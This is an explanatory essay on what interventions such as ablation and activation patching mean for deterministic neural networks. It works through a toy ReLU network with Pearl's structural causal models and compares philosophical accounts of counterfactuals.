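# What Interventions on Deterministic Neural Networks Mean

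## Deterministic networks and the edits made to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a network produces between input and output, and much of their evidence comes from interventions. In an intervention, a researcher overrides one of these numbers during a run, lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher usually concludes that the overridden part was a cause of the output, and sometimes makes the stronger claim that the part carries out a particular step of an algorithm. Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

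These networks are deterministic, meaning that the input and the network's fixed parameters determine every internal value. Without an edit, no internal value could have been different on the same input. This makes the experiments very clean by the standards of most sciences, but it also makes their results awkward to interpret, because calling something a cause usually means that the outcome would have been different without it.

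### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of smaller functions in sequence, its layers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a small example:

H1 = f1(X)
H2 = f2(H1)
Y = f3(H2)

X is the input and Y the output. H1 and H2 are activations, the numbers (or lists of numbers) that the network computes in between. The functions contain weights, which are numbers set by training and fixed while the network is in use. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is a unit that produces one such number. A run, or forward pass, computes Y from one input X. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can edit separately, such as a single neuron, a larger block, or a direction in a layer (a weighted combination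 of many neurons).

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the chain has some extra structure. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. First come the attention heads, each of which computes how relevant the positions so far are to the current one and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them. Then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

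h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The stream at any depth is the sum of the initial encoding and everything the components so far have added, so a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the other terms alone. But every later component takes the sum as its input, so a change in an early layer can alter what almost everything downstream computes.

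Finally, the model turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. These next-token probabilities are the network's output, and choosing a token from them is a separate step.

### Where chance comes in

A neural network computes its output probabilities without randomness. As Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed edit yield one set of activations and one output. For the same reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) leave probability out of their theory of network interventions in *Causal Abstraction*. In their framework, a network without loops has exactly one solution, meaning one assignment of values that satisfies all its equations. They also point out that networks are unusual objects of study because researchers can measure and manipulate their activations with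 perfect precision, whereas nobody can set a single variable in an economy or a brain to an exact value and hold it there.

Randomness enters text generation when a program picks a token. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) model generation as two alternating functions. The network maps the text so far to a probability distribution, and a sampler maps that distribution and random noise to a token. The sampler they use adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, each token is chosen with the probability the network assigned to it. Once the noise is fixed, the sampler is deterministic, like the network.

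Chatzi and colleagues' method saves the state of the random-number generator at every step and replays it. For example, if a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea, they can change "blue" to "purple", rerun the sampler with the same noise and get a continuation about lavender. Reusing the original random seed would not be enough if the edited text had a different number of tokens, because the generator would be out of step.

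In this procedure, samplers that produce exactly the same probabilities can still differ in which token they would have produced had the distribution been different. Chatzi and colleagues therefore have to stipulate a sampler before their counterfactual has a definite answer. The network's own functions don't have to be stipulated, because anyone with the weights can look them up.

Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove chance by always choosing the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace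 as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Researchers disagree about why the order varies. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor, which would make the variation close to random. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the forward pass. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave results identical to the last bit, and a normal forward pass contains no operation whose order of addition depends on which processor core finishes first. The order changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server handles together, because the software splits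 up its sums differently for different batch sizes. When the company substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The second account looks right. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve set-ups that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size, so their results fit it just as well. In a later experiment that included a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*) ran a small model on the same sequences twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The top token was always the same in the two solo runs. Batching changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and only where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other. In a separate comparison using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, batching never changed the top token.

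Small differences of this kind can still grow in long texts, because one changed token alters the input for every later token. When Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy across the twelve set-ups had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a 16-bit format and zero in a 32-bit format.

Rounding changes a single forward pass only slightly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size moved a Gemma model's activations by a median of about 0.5% in a 16-bit format, and describes this as rounding noise, with no qualitative change in the computation. A researcher who records an activation at one batch size and inserts it at another can expect errors of about that size, and has reason to distrust any effect that is no larger. The network is still deterministic in the sense that matters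 here, because its activations are fixed if hardware, software and batch size count as part of the input. And when interpretability researchers ask what would have happened had an activation been different, they don't mean a difference in rounding.

### Ablation, patching and causal abstraction

Ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a randomly chosen input, then measures how much worse the network does. If ablating one attention head leaves a model unable to complete a certain kind of sentence, the head evidently matters for sentences of that kind. The choice of replacement value affects the result.

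Activation patching replaces an activation with the same component's value on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention, which the literature uses inconsistently. The experiment takes three runs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the base input is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third run repeats the base input but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its value from the source run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", *PatchLens* concludes that the activation was causally sufficient for that answer in the new context.

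Researchers often put a number on the shift. Take some score of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and compute

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

If the base run scores −4, the source run 6 and the patched run 1, the recovery is 5/10, so the patch has moved the output halfway from the base score to the source score. Asiaee limits recovery to between 0 and 1, since a patch can also overshoot the source score or push the output the wrong way.

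Causal abstraction, the third practice, goes beyond listing the components that matter. It relates a network to a simpler causal model, normally an algorithm that a person can follow, and it holds when matching interventions on the two give matching results. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that correctly adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), this algorithm gives a subtotal of 4 and an output of 9. On (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9. If this 9 replaces the 4 in the first calculation, the algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the corresponding patch in the network, where the subtotal is supposed to be. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis. If that location actually held the sum of the last two numbers, the patched network would return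 1 + 11 = 12, even though its unpatched outputs would be just as correct.

### The puzzle

One way to describe the result of the Colosseum experiment is that if the activation at this layer had been what it is for the Eiffel Tower, the model would have answered "Paris". In everyday causal reasoning, such a sentence describes something that could have happened. For example, a patient who took a drug might have forgotten it that morning, with everything else about their health the same. But the network could not have produced a different activation on the Colosseum prompt without an edit, because the prompt and the weights determine its value.

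*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses a common definition of counterfactuals, in which the counterfactual output is the one that an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. In a network with frozen weights, the only external factor is the prompt (ignoring rounding), and the prompt determines each activation. An activation could therefore have been different only if the prompt were different or the network computed that activation differently.

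Clockwork is also deterministic, and people readily say that a clock stopped because a gear broke. The comparison holds only up to a point, because gears do break, whereas an activation always has the value its inputs determine unless someone edits the run or the hardware fails. The edited run is deterministic too, so anyone can repeat it and get the same result. It remains unclear how much we can infer from that result about the unedited run.

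### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the question easier to pin down. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, two internal activations, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = x1
h2 = x1 + x2
y = h1 + h2 + 5·ReLU(h1 − h2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a very common nonlinear function. According to Barez and colleagues, the original transformer used it in its MLP blocks. ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns everything else into 0, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The network has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, so four runs cover everything it can do without edits.

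| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | 5·ReLU(h1 − h2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The output is the two inputs read as a binary number. The ReLU term is zero in all four runs, because h1 − h2 always equals −x2, which is never positive. On these inputs, the network gives the same output as a simpler one with y = h1 + h2.

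## The network as a causal model

The toy network and the simpler formula y = h1 + h2 give the same output on all four inputs, but they are different causal models. A causal model includes each function in full, including the values it would return for arguments that never occur in any run. So a question about changing one activation can still have a definite answer, even if that activation could not have been different on its own.

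### Variables, functions and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework, and his version also has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and usually a probability distribution over them. Geiger and colleagues use a deterministic version, which consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one function per variable, called its mechanism. The toy network fits this definition, with x1, x2, h1, h2 and y as the variables. Running it on an input means fixing x1 and x2 and solving the equations for h1, h2 and y.

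The functions also determine the arrows of the causal graph. One variable is a parent of another if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing the first changes the output of the second's function. For example, h1 is a parent of y because y drops from 2 to 1 when h1 goes from 1 to 0 and h2 stays at 1. But h1 isn't a parent of h2, because h2's function doesn't contain h1. The definition includes settings that no input produces, so h1 can be a cause of y even though it never varies independently of x1.

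An intervention changes one or more functions and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, written with Pearl's do-operator as, for example, do(h1 = 0). Zero ablation and activation patching are both hard interventions because the inserted value does not depend on the current input. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, such as h1 = x2. Geiger and colleagues add a more general kind called an "interventional", which is a rule that takes the old function and returns a new one. In steering, for example, researchers add a fixed vector to whatever the network computes at some layer, which in the toy network might turn h1 = x1 into h1 = x1 + 3.

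They need the general kind because a concept in a network often lies along a direction that runs across many neurons, and a researcher changing the value along that direction has to preserve the rest. They compare this to editing a single digit. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397 and 512 into 592, whereas setting the whole number to a constant would give the same result for both. Digit edits still share two properties with hard interventions. Edits to different digits can be made in any order, and a second edit to the same digit overrides the first. Any family of edits with these two properties works exactly like setting variables in some other description of the system. Steering lacks the second property because its edits add up, so adding 3 twice adds 6.

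### Three steps for a single run

Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. If the four inputs are equally common, the toy network gives a different number for each rung. For the association, we average the output over the runs in which h1 happens to be 0. These are the inputs 00 and 01, with outputs 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. For the intervention, we set h1 to 0 on all four inputs. The outputs are then 0, 1, 1 and 2, with an average of 1. The two averages differ because the second also includes the inputs that start with 1, and x1 still reaches the output through h2.

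A counterfactual concerns one particular run. The network returned 2 on input 10, and we can ask what it would have returned if h1 had been 0. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) gives a procedure for answering such questions, with three steps now usually called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction uses what happened to work out the background conditions. Here they are x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.
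2. Action replaces the function of the variable in question. The equation h1 = x1 becomes h1 = 0, and the other equations stay.
3. Prediction solves the new equations under the old background conditions. This gives h2 = 1 + 0 = 1 and y = 0 + 1 + 5·ReLU(−1) = 1.

The output would have been 1. Throughout the calculation x1 remains 1, although in the unedited network h1 = 0 would imply x1 = 0. Balke and Pearl intend this result and illustrate it with a firing squad. A rifleman, Bob, fires if and only if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if Bob fires or the captain signals (there are other riflemen). Bob fired and the prisoner died. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would still have died, because the captain signalled. The procedure cuts the link from the captain to Bob so that we don't infer from Bob not firing that the captain never signalled. That backward inference is called backtracking,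 and it belongs to a different kind of counterfactual.

### Hidden conditions in medicine, open ones in networks

Abduction is easy in that story because the signal can be inferred from Bob's shot. Balke and Pearl also give a version that allows for accidents, in which the captain signals to release the prisoner but the prisoner dies anyway. A single abnormal event could explain the death. Either Bob fired despite the signal, or the prisoner died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have survived under the first explanation but not the second. The observations fit both explanations, so the answer to the counterfactual question depends on which accident is more likely.

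This problem is common in medicine. If half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a large trial recover, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would not have recovered without it and prevent the other half from recovering. A treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway under the first explanation, but not under the second. A bigger trial of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, because no patient goes through the same illness both with and without the drug.

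For a neural network, the background conditions are the input and the weights, and the researcher has both. Abduction then just means reading the prompt, plus the sampler's random numbers if the question is about generated text. Without the input, the researcher loses this advantage over medicine. Someone who had only a log entry showing h1 = 1 couldn't tell whether the input was 10 or 11, and so couldn't tell whether setting h1 to 0 would give an output of 1 or 2.

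### Effects that combine two runs

Recording and replaying also lets researchers measure quantities that nobody can observe in a patient. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and also acts on the heart in other ways, and a doctor wants to know how much of its benefit comes through blood pressure. The indirect effect compares an untreated patient with the same untreated patient at the blood pressure they would have had under treatment. That blood pressure is hypothetical, because the patient wasn't treated. Studies of patients can estimate such effects for groups, but only with assumptions.

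Geiger and colleagues define the corresponding effects for a change of input from x to x′, with Z as the component in between:

total = y(x′) − y(x)
direct = y(x′, with Z as it was on x) − y(x)
indirect = y(x, with Z as it was on x′) − y(x)

Take the change from 11 to 01 in the toy network, with h1 as the component in between. The outputs are 3 and 1, so the total effect is −2. For the indirect effect, record h1 = 0 on input 01 and insert it into the run on 11. Now h2 is still 2 and the output is 2, a change of −1. For the direct effect, record h1 = 1 on 11 and insert it into the run on 01, where h2 is 1. The output is again 2, so this effect is −1 too. The first input digit reaches the output both through h1 and through h2, and each route carries half of the change. (The two parts don't always add up to the total when a network is nonlinear.)

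An activation patching experiment measures an indirect effect in this sense. The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Patching can therefore succeed for trivial reasons. In a plain chain of layers, the input's entire effect on the output passes through every layer, so replacing a whole layer with its values from the source input always gives full recovery. The experiment becomes informative when the researcher replaces only part of a layer.

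Path patching isolates the connection between two components. The researcher gives an early component its value from the source input, freezes selected other components at their base values, and records the resulting value of one later component. They then insert only that recorded value into another run on the base input. The value comes from an edited run, so it may not be one that either input would produce on its own, but computing it takes only one more pass.

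*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on circuit analysis, objects that Pearl's do-operator describes a single world while patching compares two computations, and recommends a different formalism. A different formalism seems unnecessary for computing the result. Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention as a hard intervention whose constant comes from a second run, and once recorded, that constant is just a number.

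### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". As an example, they ask how a model would have answered a prompt about the Eiffel Tower if its fifth layer had held the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. In their view, activation patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. They describe abduction as inferring hidden factors, beyond the recorded activations, that explain this particular forward pass.

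A rerun can settle a counterfactual question about an activation that the researcher can name by its place in the network, because the code and the weights are the structural model. Once the prompt and the numerical set-up are fixed, no hidden factor is left to infer, and the prediction step is the rest of the forward pass. A rerun can likewise settle whether an ablation would have changed the output on one prompt, a claim that Joshi and colleagues also place on the counterfactual rung. Whether that ablation is a good way to represent the component's absence is a separate question.

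Joshi and colleagues list two questions as open: when patching matches a counterfactual in a transformer, and whether there are tasks on which interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. With named activations, patching matches the counterfactual whenever the rerun keeps the same prompt, weights and numerical set-up. The interventional and counterfactual answers can differ when researchers average over prompts, as they usually do. In the toy network, setting h1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.5 on average, but on each of the four inputs it either lowers the output by 1 or leaves it unchanged.

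Their pessimism is more justified for concepts. To test whether a model would have refused a request if it had not represented the request as harmful, a researcher first has to decide which activations, or which direction among them, represent harmfulness. No line of the code computes it, and several candidates may fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

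The difficulty already appears in the toy network. Suppose we ask what the output on input 10 would have been if the information that x1 = 1 had been missing inside the network. The activation h1 is a perfect copy of x1, and setting h1 alone to 0 gives an output of 1. But h2 also contains x1, and removing x1 from both activations sets both to 0 and gives an output of 0. Both reruns are exact, but their outputs differ because each edit corresponds to a different reading of the question. Repeating either rerun cannot show which reading was meant.

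Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this problem for autoencoders, networks trained to translate activations into a more readable code and back. If an invertible function scrambles the code and the decoder undoes the scrambling, the reconstruction is just as good. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't establish that one element of the code stands for speech and another for music. Establishing that requires extra constraints or suitable data. For instance, if every pair of prompts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, a researcher can't test whether the model handles the two separately. Such constraints or data are the "controlled supervision" they have in mind, and for concepts it does look necessary.

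### Why correlations don't reveal the structure

Researchers in most sciences can't read causal structure from source code, so they sometimes try to infer it from correlations. Constraint-based causal discovery tests which variables are independent given which others, then looks for a graph that implies the same pattern. A rule called d-separation determines which independences a graph implies. In the chain X → Y → Z, for example, conditioning on Y blocks the path, so X gives no further information about Z once Y is known.

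The approach assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness. Under the Markov condition, every independence that the graph implies also holds in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no other independences. It is the less secure of the two, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions the classic failure, in which effects along two paths cancel out.

Determinism makes faithfulness fail without any such coincidence. If Y in the chain is a function of X, then the value of X fixes the value of Y, so Y and Z are independent given X even though Y directly causes Z. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this example to show that the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, is unsound when there are deterministic relations.

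In the toy network, a method that tried every condition would delete the entire graph. Given both inputs, h1, h2 and y are constants, and a constant is independent of everything, so h1 and y are independent. Given y, which encodes both inputs, x1 and h1 are constants too. Each of the network's five arrows connects two variables that become independent under one of these two conditions. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several fixes. One recovers a reduced model without the deterministic variables, which for a neural network would leave only the input.

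Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored space models* that the problem lies in the graphs themselves, not just in particular algorithms. In their example, X is a list of numbers, Y is its mean, and Z is the mean plus independent noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and also independent of Y given X. If a graph represented both facts by d-separation, it would also imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false because Z contains the mean. So no graph has exactly the right independences. They add that D-separation (with a capital D), an extension meant for deterministic variables, doesn't cover this case either.

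Factored space models replace the arrows with independent background factors and treat every variable as a function of these factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. A conditional version also handles determinism, since h1 has an empty history given both inputs. The framework gives derived quantities, such as the temperature of a gas, the same status as the variables they derive from, such as the energies of its particles. This would suit interpretability, where the concepts of interest are functions of activations, but Garrabrant and colleagues mention that application without developing it.

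Histories also define an order, in which one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. With the two inputs as factors, the history of h1 is {x1}, and the history of both h2 and y is {x1, x2}. So h1 comes before h2, although editing h1 never changes h2, and h2 and y are tied, although the code computes y from h2. In a large network, where most late activations depend on the whole input, nearly all variables would be tied.

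Garrabrant and colleagues have a construction that avoids this, but it starts from a known causal graph. It gives each variable one factor for every combination of values its parents can take, and that factor fixes how the variable responds to the combination. The order then matches the graph, with h2 before y and no order between h1 and h2. The additional factors let the mechanisms vary, and an intervention also changes mechanisms. A factored space model can therefore describe the correlations in a deterministic network more accurately than a graph can, but we still can't tell from unedited runs which activation feeds which.

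*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* lists the failure of d-separation as a limitation of structural causal models. The limitation is serious for anyone who has only recordings of activations, but someone who has the weights can compute the effect of an edit directly from the functions, without assuming faithfulness.

### Whether the code fixes the graph

Access to the code might seem to settle what the causal graph is. A program lists its operations in order, and a researcher can override each one. But different programs can compute the same function. Here is another version of the toy network:

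s = 2x1 + x2
d = −x2
y = s + 5·ReLU(d)

Since s equals h1 + h2 and d equals h1 − h2, the output is the same for every input, including numbers other than 0 and 1, but the routes through the network are different. When the input changed from 11 to 01, half of the effect went through h1. In the new version, all of it goes through s. The edit that set h1 to 0 on input 10 now looks like a change to two variables, with s going from 2 to 1 and d from 0 to −1.

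Geiger and colleagues call such an invertible change of variables a bijective translation. In one of their examples, a small network computes whether two inputs are both 1, and its two intermediate variables hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinates back gives two new variables that each hold exactly one input. The authors treat the two models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up and prove that every hard intervention on the new variables has a counterpart among the general edits to the old ones. So the translation loses no experimental result. But it changes which edits count as edits to a single component, and therefore how much of an effect we attribute to one component.

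Transformer weights allow this freedom. An attention head multiplies the information at each position by one matrix, mixes the results across positions, and multiplies the mixture by a second matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix after the first and its inverse before the second would change the numbers in between but not the head's output, apart from rounding. A finding about one of those numbers therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Nonlinear functions limit this freedom. ReLU acts on each number separately, so rotating its inputs usually changes the result. In the toy network, ReLU acts on h1 − h2, which is a reason to take d seriously as a variable even though it has no name in the original program.

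Other rewritings remove variables. The single line y = 2x1 + x2 + 5·ReLU(−x2) computes the same outputs but contains no h1, so a question about h1 doesn't refer to anything in it. A rewriting can also include too much detail. The partial sums inside a matrix multiplication are intermediate values too, and they change with the batch size, but researchers don't normally count them as components.

The computation graph is therefore a correct causal graph for edits to the program as written, and one of many for the function the program computes. Even once the variables are chosen, patching experiments may not determine how they are connected. In a toy experiment, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* scored candidate subcircuits by swapping their activations, or those of the rest of the network, between two inputs. One set of components scored highest, but versions of it with different connections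 all scored the same. The post suggests that telling them apart may require studying the weights instead of the activations.

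## Changing the mechanism or changing the input

On input 10, the toy network computes h1 = 1 and returns 2. There are two reasonable ways to work out what it would have returned if h1 had been 0. One is to overwrite h1 while keeping the input at 10, which gives an output of 1. The other is to keep the equations and change x1 to 0, which makes h1 equal 0. The input is then 00, and the network returns 0.

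The answer of 1 comes from an interventional counterfactual, which changes a mechanism and keeps the background conditions. The answer of 0 comes from a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps every mechanism and changes the background conditions. Philosophers have long argued over which of the two people mean when they say "if it had been otherwise", though they usually discuss the whole universe rather than a network.

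### The past or the laws

If the world is deterministic, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens, including how often you blinked while reading the last paragraph. Yet it seems obvious that if you had blinked once more, the distant past would have been the same and the laws would still have held. Dorr (2016) turns this into a formal puzzle in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*. If the past and the laws would both have been the same, and anything they entail would also have been true, then if you had blinked once more, you would not have blinked once more.

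Dorr points out that people can easily say how many dominoes would have fallen in a fully deterministic arrangement, and it would be strange if they were always wrong. That is a reason not to accept the conclusion above and dismiss such questions as senseless in a deterministic world. He also sees no good reason to deny that if the premises would have been true, whatever they entail would have been true too. So either the past would have been different or a law would have been broken.

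*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) points out that the same choice arises in any deterministic causal model. In a neural network, the weights and functions correspond to the laws, and the prompt corresponds to the past. Saying that an activation "could not have been different" just means that we can't change it while holding both fixed.

### Lewis's small miracles

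*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) gives the best-known defence of breaking a law of nature. Lewis thinks counterfactuals are vague and that context makes them more precise. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that the second reasoning can be right in some contexts, but he regards the first as the standard reading.

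To make the standard reading precise, Lewis compares possible worlds. He imagines a deterministic world in which President Nixon never presses the nuclear button, though the launch system works perfectly, and asks what would have happened if he had. There are four main candidates for the closest world in which he presses it:

- History is exactly the same until shortly before, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button and there is a nuclear war.
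- No law is ever broken, but the past is different all the way back.
- The extra neurons fire, and then another small miracle stops the signal to the missiles. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint and his memories remain.
- The extra neurons fire, and then an enormous miracle stops the signal and erases every trace, so that history returns exactly to its actual course.

Most people would say that there would have been a war, so Lewis needs a measure of similarity that puts the first world closest. He gives the most weight to avoiding large, widespread violations of law, then to having a large region of exact match with the actual world, and then to avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. A "miracle" here is an event that our laws would rule out. It doesn't break the laws of the world in which it happens, since a law has no exceptions in its own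 world.

Lewis also wanted this measure to explain why the future depends on the present while the past doesn't. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that it fails in many ordinary cases. Loewer explains the problem in *Counterfactuals and the second law* by running history backwards. In some possible worlds, the past is completely different, Nixon presses the button, and a small miracle just afterwards makes everything match our world exactly from then on. By Lewis's rules, such a world is at least as close to ours as the one with the war.

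Pearl avoids this problem by changing equations instead of comparing worlds. In a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he calls these changes "principled minisurgeries". The equations specify which variables depend on which, so changing one equation affects only the variables computed from it. This suits neural networks well because their code specifies the direction of computation, so nobody has to derive it from a measure of similarity.

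### Keeping the laws

Dorr holds instead that if you had blinked, the laws would still have held without exception, but the past would have been microscopically different all along. This is possible because small differences tend to grow quickly in our world. He argues that for almost any pattern of firing in your neurons, some lawful history stays extremely close to the actual one until a few seconds ago and then leads to that pattern.

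Dorr's main argument against miracles is about Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true. Frank is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. If any departure from actual history would have required a miracle, then it follows, absurdly in Dorr's view, that Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern.

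On Dorr's view, the past depends on the present, which may look like backward causation. Dorr replies that Lewis can't object to this, because Lewis also allows the immediate past to change. For example, if a match a foot away from the striking surface had been struck, it would have had to start moving a little earlier. Dorr finds the dependence in his own view less worrying than Lewis's because it involves only microscopic facts about the past.

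Loewer keeps the laws too, but relies on probability. He holds fixed the large-scale state of the world, such as temperatures and densities in small regions, shortly before the event and lets the microscopic details vary. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would very likely have been a nuclear war" is true if war is very probable given that state and the button press. In *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals* (2023), he proposes that this use of objective probability replace similarity between worlds.

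An intervention on a program can be a lawful event in physics. The equation h1 = x1 is a description of what a processor does when it works properly, not a law of nature, and a stray particle could flip a bit in memory without breaking any physical law. So someone who wants to keep the laws of nature need not prefer to change the prompt.

Lewis's measure seems to favour the intervention. Exact match with actual history lasts longest if the user types the same prompt and a few bits flip just before the network uses them. The other two theories give less clear verdicts. Dorr thinks that the laws and the approximate past allow even for gusts of air that type out *Hamlet* on a keyboard, so they surely allow for flipped bits. But for ordinary counterfactuals he prefers an earlier, less spectacular divergence, and a user typing something else is less spectacular than a memory fault. Loewer's rule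 goes back to the latest point at which an event about as probable as a human decision could have made the difference. That could be the user's decision to type another prompt, or a researcher's decision to overwrite h1.

These theories therefore don't settle which answer is right for a network, but researchers don't need them to, because they can state which procedure they followed. The dilemma is hard for the universe because nothing outside it could intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes Pearl's remark that causality disappears once a model includes the whole universe, since the manipulator and the manipulated are no longer distinct. A network, however, can be changed from outside. The argument about Frank is also unconvincing for a network, because nobody would find it absurd that if h1 had been 0 on input 10, the network would not have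 computed h1 as x1.

### Backtracking as a calculation

Interventional counterfactuals have long had an exact definition in structural causal models, through Pearl's three steps. Von Kügelgen and colleagues provide one for backtracking. Their example has three variables, each with its own background term:

X = U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = X + Y + U_Z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms must be U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. To find what Z would have been if Y had been 3, we intervene by replacing the equation for Y with Y = 3 and keeping the background terms. X is still 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

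Backtracking keeps all three equations, so X + U_Y has to equal 3, and there are infinitely many ways to achieve that. Here are three of them, with U_Z left at −1:

| What changes | X | U_Y | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| U_X and U_Y equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a "backtracking conditional", which the equations don't determine. It specifies the probability of each alternative set of background terms given the actual ones. If it favours values close to the actual ones and treats changes to U_X and U_Y as equally likely, the most probable answer is 3.5. The answer moves towards 3 if U_X is much less likely to change than U_Y, and towards 4 if U_X is much more likely to change.

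The toy network has the same ambiguity. Inputs 00 and 01 both give h1 = 0, but the network outputs 0 for 00 and 1 for 01. The backtracking answer of 0 seemed natural because 00 is closer to 10 than 01 is, if we count changed digits. There is no agreed measure of closeness for prompts to a language model.

The backtracking answer, which comes from changing the input, might not be interesting. In the patching example with the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower, we could ask what the model would have answered if an activation had the value it has for the Eiffel Tower. The prompts that produce this activation presumably mention the Eiffel Tower, so the backtracking answer is "Paris", and it would be "Paris" even if the activation had no effect on anything.

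Sometimes there is no backtracking answer. If Y is defined as equal to X, no choice of background conditions makes them different. In the toy network, no input makes x1 equal 1 and h1 equal 0, although an intervention can.

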